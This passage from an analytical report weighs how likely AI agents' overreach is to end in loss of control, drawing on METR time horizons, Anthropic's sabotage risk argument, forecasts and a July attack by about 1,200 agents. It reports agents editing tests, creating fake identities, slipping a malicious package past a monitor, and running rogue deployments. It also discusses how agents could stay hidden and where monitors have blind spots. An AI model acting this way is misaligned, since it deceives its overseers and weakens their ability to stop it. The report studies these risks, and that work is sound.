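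More expected harm need not mean more loss of control. If people can always end a case once they find it, the newer agent causes more failures, but all of them are limited. METR's judgement in the spring was roughly that a sizeable rogue deployment had a close to zero chance of surviving a determined shutdown. If that chance is above zero, the number of cases that get past the safeguards becomes important. For example, if one in every 1,000 of those cases also survived a shutdown, the newer agent's four cases a month would give the company about a 5% chance of such an event in a year.

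### Longer tasks and the skill of staying hidden

The usual measure of agents' progress is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to finish it, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent itself works for five hours.

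Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours on software tasks. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months later, and Cotra (2026) reported in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, that its horizon was about 12 hours. In January she had thought the most likely horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, but she soon considered this much too low. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few long tasks and the model could already do most of them. Agents have completed longer tasks when they can easily check their own progress. In the MirrorCode benchmark, where an agent must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code, agents have completed tasks that would take people weeks.

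*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that progress is still exponential on tasks where a program can check the answer, but that results are weaker on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its researchers judged none of the tests useful.

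The same proportional increase on the trend line can also represent different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take half an hour. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. By this analysis, agents' recent gains on tasks of several hours represent more progress than some of their earlier gains.

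AI models do worse on real work than benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A model with an extrapolated horizon of 33 hours would therefore manage tasks of about an hour in OpenAI's own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

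Keeping a rogue deployment hidden is closer to this messy work than to a benchmark. The agents get no score showing whether they have been detected, and they can't practise against the security team without risking discovery. An agent trying to break into a server, by contrast, knows at once whether it has succeeded. If progress continues to be fastest where results are easy to check, agents should improve at breaking in faster than at hiding. That would lead to more large, fairly conspicuous attacks like July's.

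Hiding also requires more reliability than a 50% horizon measures. METR (2026) explains that measuring even a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no scoring errors. Suppose a rogue group makes a visible mistake on 1% of days. If staff recognise every mistake as a sign of rogue activity, the group has a 37% chance of lasting 100 days. If they recognise only one in ten, its chance rises to about 90%, even though the agents are no more skilful. OpenAI's record with the message boards suggests that the second assumption is plausible.

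Better models can help the defenders too. Hugging Face used one to reconstruct the attack, and many monitors are themselves AI models. But Anthropic expects monitoring to become harder as models advance, and its safety work may have less time to catch up. METR estimated this autumn that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). At double speed, agents that might have needed another year to become capable of staying hidden would need only six months.

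## How large is the risk, and how is it judged?

Nobody has a tested way to measure how likely overreach is to end in loss of control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science "nascent" and says it has no settled methods. She thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI systems that do AI research might suddenly produce much more capable ones.

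The published judgements of companies, researchers and forecasters are therefore mostly arguments, and they don't all cover the same thing. Some cover only a company's current models, some cover any AI catastrophe by 2050, and one of the most quoted isn't a probability.

### Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low"

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic still rated the risk "very low" in February and April 2026. In August it raised the rating to "low", and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited the recent cybersecurity incidents.

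Neither label comes with a probability, so outsiders can't tell how big the change was. Labels without numbers are also easy to mix up. In June, Anthropic (2026) had to correct its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 because the summary gave the risk as "low" and a later section gave it as "very low".

The August rating covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2 that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. It accounts for harm these models might do by corrupting their successors, but not for the risk from models Anthropic builds next year, so someone could accept the rating and still expect serious trouble by 2028.

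### The argument behind the August rating

Anthropic looks at eight ways a model inside an organisation could raise the risk of catastrophe. The model could deliberately do poor safety research, either in general or on chosen projects. It could plant hidden flaws in code or poison the training data of later models. It could copy itself to outside computers or keep a rogue deployment running inside the company. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in governments. According to *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), the company was already using nearly the same list in February.

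The company then divides misalignment into three kinds and, for each, multiplies three quantities:

risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards miss

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm | Share that safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, such as reckless pursuit of a task | High | Low | Low |
| Hidden and severe, in a wide range of situations | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
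| Hidden and severe, only in particular situations | Low for chance and harm combined | Included at left | Low |

Anthropic has seen misalignment in its models many times, but it thinks they were only trying too hard to do their tasks, and that this makes catastrophe unlikely. It also gives reasons to doubt that its models have widespread hidden misalignment. Earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed no sign of it. When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was not subtle. Alignment tests also provide many chances to detect a misaligned model.

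Misalignment that appears only in particular situations is harder to rule out, since tests may never create those situations. Here Anthropic relies more on its models' limited capabilities. To cause a catastrophe, a model would have to get many things right in a row, and the company doesn't think today's models can.

Most of this depends on the claim that the models lack strong covert capabilities. The evidence is that they are bad at complex reasoning they don't write down, at disguising their actions and at choosing moments to misbehave when they are unlikely to be caught. If the claim is false, the lack of evidence of misbehavior elsewhere is much less reassuring, because a model could have hidden that evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would then fail.

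The argument as a whole supports a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less sure of the argument. After the attack on Hugging Face, it was less confident that serious misalignment would arise only in models deliberately trained to have it. It also had not yet reviewed the transcripts from AISI's test, in which Mythos 5 created fake identities.

A small doubt about an argument can matter more than the argument's own result. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the risk is 1 in 2,000 if the claim about covert capabilities is true and 1 in 50 if it is false. Someone who is 95% sure of the claim should put the risk at:

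0.95 × 0.05% + 0.05 × 2% ≈ 0.15%

That is three times the argument's own estimate, and about two-thirds of the total comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong.

### Objections to Anthropic's argument

Mowshowitz agrees with much of this. He thinks the models probably lack strong covert capabilities for now, accepts "low" as the overall rating, and finds the report moderately reassuring. He also notes that Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a planted backdoor, as "low", so the overall rating could not have been "very low" regardless of the rest of the argument.

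His main objection is to the list of eight. Anthropic argues that each way is either unlikely or one it would catch, and concludes that the whole risk is small. But it chose the list and then prepared for what was on it, so success against those eight is little evidence that it could handle a ninth that nobody thought of.

The company also limits this part of its report to intentional harm, leaving out honest mistakes and sloppy code. Yet much of what went wrong at OpenAI, including the effect on its training runs, was a side effect of the agents pursuing other goals. Mowshowitz adds that a model may do poor safety research because it isn't motivated, which is harder to catch than deliberate sabotage. Mallen regards something close to this as the main near-term danger.

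According to the argument about safeguards, a model would probably need many attempts to cause harm, many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then fix the problem. If monitors have an independent 30% chance of catching each attempt, the chance of missing ten in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

But attempts by one model are unlikely to be independent. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the model uses, in all ten attempts, a tactic the monitor can't recognise, and that otherwise the monitor catches 37.5% of attempts. The average catch rate is still 30%, but the chance of missing all ten rises to about 21%. These numbers are invented, but such blind spots exist. One let Mythos 5's malicious package past Anthropic's own monitor, and would presumably have let the next attempt past too.

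The table's "somewhat low" rating also has a problem. If severe misalignment had spread through a model without Anthropic noticing, the company's understanding of its models would be badly wrong. Mowshowitz doubts that safeguards based on that understanding would work. The chance that the misalignment exists and the chance that safeguards miss it should therefore rise together, and rating them separately hides this.

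### What "more than 50% of the way" measures

When Cotra said the Hugging Face attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", she was describing how serious the attack was, not how likely a takeover is. She placed it on a scale between the publicly known cheats of six months earlier, in which single agents edited tests or opened answer files, and a takeover that starts with the AI company.

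The number of agents in the attack grew from one to about 1,200. If the end point is a company's whole agent workforce, and Anthropic's 30,000 is a fair example, then 1,200 is 4% of the way on a linear scale and 69% on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase counts equally. Cotra's sense of a jump fits the logarithmic scale, which is reasonable for something that grows by multiplying, but nothing in the incident shows that this scale is the right one.

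The comparison also fits some features better than others. Hundreds of agents cooperated for days on projects that outlasted individual runs, which is far beyond a lone agent editing a test. Their aims had grown much less, since they were still mostly trying to pass. Takeover would require deceiving people, and the agents made almost no effort to do that, so in this respect the attack was well short of halfway. The remaining distance may also be harder to cover, because agents would face security staff who are actively looking.

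Cotra's argument about what comes next depends on another jump of the same size, and she gave no probability for that. She did forecast that agents will probably be able to set up a covert and lasting rogue deployment within six months, by the end of February 2027. But agents might never use that ability, and even a successful rogue deployment would be only the first step in the sequence she describes.

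The forecast will be hard to check. It may turn out wrong because a company took the warning seriously and tightened its security, and it would also seem wrong if a deployment happened but nobody found it. The best check would be another assessment like the one METR carried out at four companies in the spring.

### Why the UN panel gave no number

In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, published a brief on the attack. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* gives no probability or date for severe loss of control. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel says it doesn't predict such an outcome, but also doesn't treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

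This is understandable because the panel's brief separates what happened in the incident from what might happen with more capable agents. A single episode that people ended isn't enough to estimate how often more capable agents would cause a loss of control. The panel also thinks that no one company or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, says loss of control could result when a system has a goal people don't want, it can act on that goal, and its surroundings don't prevent it. All three conditions were met in July, but each can change with the next model or security update.

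A numerical estimate of the risk also requires a clearly defined event. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. OpenAI failed to reliably constrain its agents for several weeks, so on a literal reading the event has already happened. An estimate would therefore depend on what counts as "severe".

Without a published probability, governments and companies will still have to decide how much to spend on prevention, and they will rely on unstated estimates. But a figure from a UN panel would carry more authority than the evidence could support.

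Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about models, and so neglects corporate liability. This is a little unfair, because the panel's first lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. But the panel does call the way companies train agents the more serious concern. If Tucker and colleagues are right, the risk depends mainly on how companies behave, and courts and regulators could reduce it without any advance in alignment.

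### Forecasts with numbers

Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, has given the most specific estimate from a named researcher. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and be made safe. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) puts the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, which implies that the yearly risk rises to nearly 6% in the second and third years. He presents the figures as subjective beliefs and says he has no model that gives precise or stable estimates.

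Overreach is only part of his reasoning. His first premise is that AI could soon take over AI research completely. He thinks the six months after that could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. His second premise is that developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could motivate the agents to undermine human control. He takes the recent incidents as evidence that this is more than a theory. Someone who accepted the second premise but rejected the first would give a much lower estimate.

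Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes this estimate as an example of people making up a number because there are too many considerations to keep in their heads. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a survey in which dozens of officials put the chance of losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the US Defense Department. The number of officials who answered 10% or more doesn't show what a typical respondent answered.

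Larger panels give much lower figures for catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. Its latest survey on AI risk ended on 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) report the experts' figures, and *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* quotes the superforecasters' figures for the worst outcomes.

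| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | 4% within one year, 15% within three |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Over 10% within a decade |
| Median expert | AI event that kills at least a tenth of humanity | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 |
| Median superforecaster | The same | 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050, 2.4% by 2100 |
| Median expert | AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% by 2050 |
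| Median superforecaster | The same | 70% by 2050 |

None of these estimates isolates the risk that overreach leads to loss of control. They also count misuse, accidents or sudden leaps in capability, and most are estimates of deaths rather than loss of control. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July* is a question about whether anyone will confirm by the end of this year that the agents in the July attack took some of OpenAI's model weights. Its 14 forecasters put the chance at 7%. That forecast is about a past event and depends on confirmation within months, so it doesn't measure the risk of another attack.

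The panels' figures fit an expectation of mostly bounded failures, meaning AI disasters that are terrible but end. Superforecasters think an AI disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage is more likely than not by 2050, and about 80 times as likely as one that kills a tenth of humanity.

It is hard to know how much to trust the low estimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. For example, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did. Experts also underestimated progress, but by less. However, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters and experts on 38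 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and found them about equally accurate overall.

Underestimating how fast AI improves would contribute to underestimating how dangerous it is if people think danger comes with capability, but the two errors are separate. A good record on ordinary questions also doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting a loss of control, which has never happened. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how this skill declines on less traditional ones.

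### Multiplying the links of a chain

One way to estimate the risk is to break the path to disaster into steps, estimate the probability of each, and multiply. Cotra's path, from a lasting rogue deployment to hard power, has five steps. Using invented values, a 50% probability for every step gives 0.5⁵, or about 3%, while 80% for every step gives about 33%. Both inputs may feel like "quite possible", but the results differ by a factor of about ten.

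The best-known calculation of this sort is in Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first circulated in 2021. Carlsmith estimated the probability that each of six steps would come true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones had.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build advanced AI that plans and acts strategically, at a feasible cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
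| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until people permanently lose power | 40% |
| The outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for each step gives about 5%, though he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. This dispute is about his fifth step, that people would fail to contain a serious failure caused by power-seeking AI and it would keep growing. He gave that a 40% chance. The July attack is weak evidence about this step because the damage was far below $1 trillion and the agents weren't clearly seeking power for its own sake.

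People often forget the condition that the earlier steps have come true. Suppose there are two possible worlds, equally likely. In one, companies are careless and each of Cotra's links has a 90% chance. In the other they are careful and each has a 10% chance. Averaged over both worlds, every link has a 50% chance, which suggests 3% for the chain. The correct figure is:

½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%

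If the first link happens, we are probably in the careless world, so the chance of the second rises from 50% to 82%, and the chance of each later link, given the earlier ones, is close to 90%. Cotra's links plausibly share causes in this way. For example, poor monitoring would help agents start a deployment, keep it hidden and recruit.

Alternative routes also raise the total risk. Five independent routes with a 3% chance each would give about a 15% chance of at least one. Mallen's four mechanisms overlap with Cotra's chain and with one another, so the true increase would be smaller. A company can also lose control of its agents before the last link in the chain, and leaving that link out doubles the estimate from 3% to 6%.

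Longer chains can push the answer in either direction. A cautious person who never goes above 80% for any link will get at most 11% from ten links, however dangerous the situation is. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* has the opposite tendency. It takes 11 claims, any one of which would prevent doom if true, and multiplies the chances that each is false. It gets 42%, which implies an average chance of about 92% that a claim is false. If that average had been 80%, the result would have been 9%.

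The essay's final figure depends even more on what happens next. Its author gave superforecasters' 0.88% a weight of 60% and the personal estimate a weight of 40%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% ≈ 17.42%

The 80% weight the author had used a year earlier would have given about 9%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, another common method, would have given about 5% with the same weights. The author concedes that the choice is largely arbitrary. Reporting the figure to two decimal places overstates its precision, since choosing a different average can reduce it by two-thirds.

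### What a clean record can show

Another approach uses the fact that no agent has caused a catastrophe so far to put an upper limit on the risk. If the chance of a catastrophe in each trial is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 comparable trials without a catastrophe, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

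Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, and none of those runs led to a catastrophe. If every transcript counted as a comparable trial, the rate of catastrophe would be below about one in 160 million runs. A company that completed 30,000 runs a day would complete about 11 million in a year, so a rate just under that limit would mean about a 7% chance of a catastrophe each year. Ruling out a chance above 1% a year would take more than three billion runs without a catastrophe.

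The runs also aren't really comparable, because many come from older models or from tasks that offered no way to do serious harm. They aren't independent either. The 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board shared a plan, so they are more like one trial than 1,200. If we instead count each major new model as a trial, there have been perhaps ten capable enough for this to matter, and a clean record over ten trials rules out only rates above about 26%. Neither way of counting is obviously right, but counting runs makes the risk look much smaller.

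The rule fails completely if future agents differ from past ones in a way that affects the risk. For example, an agent that can't yet stay hidden will leave a clean record whether or not it would take control if it could, so its record doesn't show what a more capable agent would do.

Scheming makes this worse, because a patient schemer could behave as well as a well-aligned model for years. A track record is more informative about fitness-seekers, which Mallen expects to cause many small failures before a large one. The 2026 record contains many small failures.

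### When near misses predict disasters

Those failures can be read as warnings or as proof that the system copes. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 shows how easily people choose the second reading. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets. In one case it had burned a third of the way through a seal, and officials took this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, objected that the seals weren't supposed to erode, so erosion was a sign that something was wrong and nobody could infer safety from it.

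A near miss is good evidence of a coming disaster if the two have the same causes and only luck prevented the disaster, but not if something reliable prevented it. The yearly risk is roughly the number of near misses per year multiplied by the chance that each becomes a disaster. For example, twenty near misses a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, would mean a yearly risk of about 2%. If a disaster also requires something that was missing from all the near misses, that chance could be close to zero, however many near misses are counted.

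Luck seems to have played a large part in several of the incidents of 2026. A wary maintainer refused the code in AISI's test, Mythos 5's package apparently reached only security companies, and an unexplained halt removed the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face.

Other limits on the damage were more dependable. The models' weights stayed on OpenAI's machines, the agents had budgets that would run out, and they could not prevent staff from stopping them. A loss of control would require these barriers to fail too, so the attack is a much better predictor of further break-ins than of a takeover. But the break-in on 19 July gave the agents administrator rights in a company's cloud, which put them closer to getting past these barriers than agents in a sandbox would be.

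Near misses can also make a disaster less likely, if people respond to them. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some of their training to work on safety. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, the author reports becoming more hopeful this year about one of the 11 claims, that people could identify and stop a misaligned AI, because the recent incidents suggest that danger will grow gradually and in public, but still gives the claim only a 30% chance.

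### Where the disagreement comes from

Most people in this dispute accept the same account of what happened in July. Their estimates differ mainly because they assume different things about the future, and a single assumption can account for most of the gap. Suppose two people both give each of the last four links in Cotra's chain a 50% probability. One thinks agents' aims nearly always end with their tasks and gives the first link 5%. The other thinks training is producing agents with lasting aims and gives it 60%. Multiplying the probabilities gives overall risks of about 0.3% and nearly 4%, a twelvefold difference.

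The speed of AI progress is probably the larger source of disagreement. If automated research makes models far more capable within months, we can learn little from past incidents and may have no time to learn from new ones. This is why Christiano's three-year figure is so high. If progress is slower, companies will see several more episodes like July's before agents can resist a shutdown.

People also disagree about how reassuring it is when tests find no hidden misalignment. Anthropic considers this a good sign because it thinks its models couldn't hide it, but its critics are less willing to assume that. People who blame corporate carelessness, as Tucker and colleagues do, can be optimistic or pessimistic depending on whether they expect companies to change.

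In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested whether discussion would bring people who disagree about AI risk closer together. They recruited 22 forecasters and experts, divided into a concerned group and a sceptical group. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% in the sceptical group. Neither group moved much towards the other. Over the next thousand years, however, the sceptics put the chance of severe harm to humanity from AI at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%, so a large part of their disagreement was about timing.

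The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.
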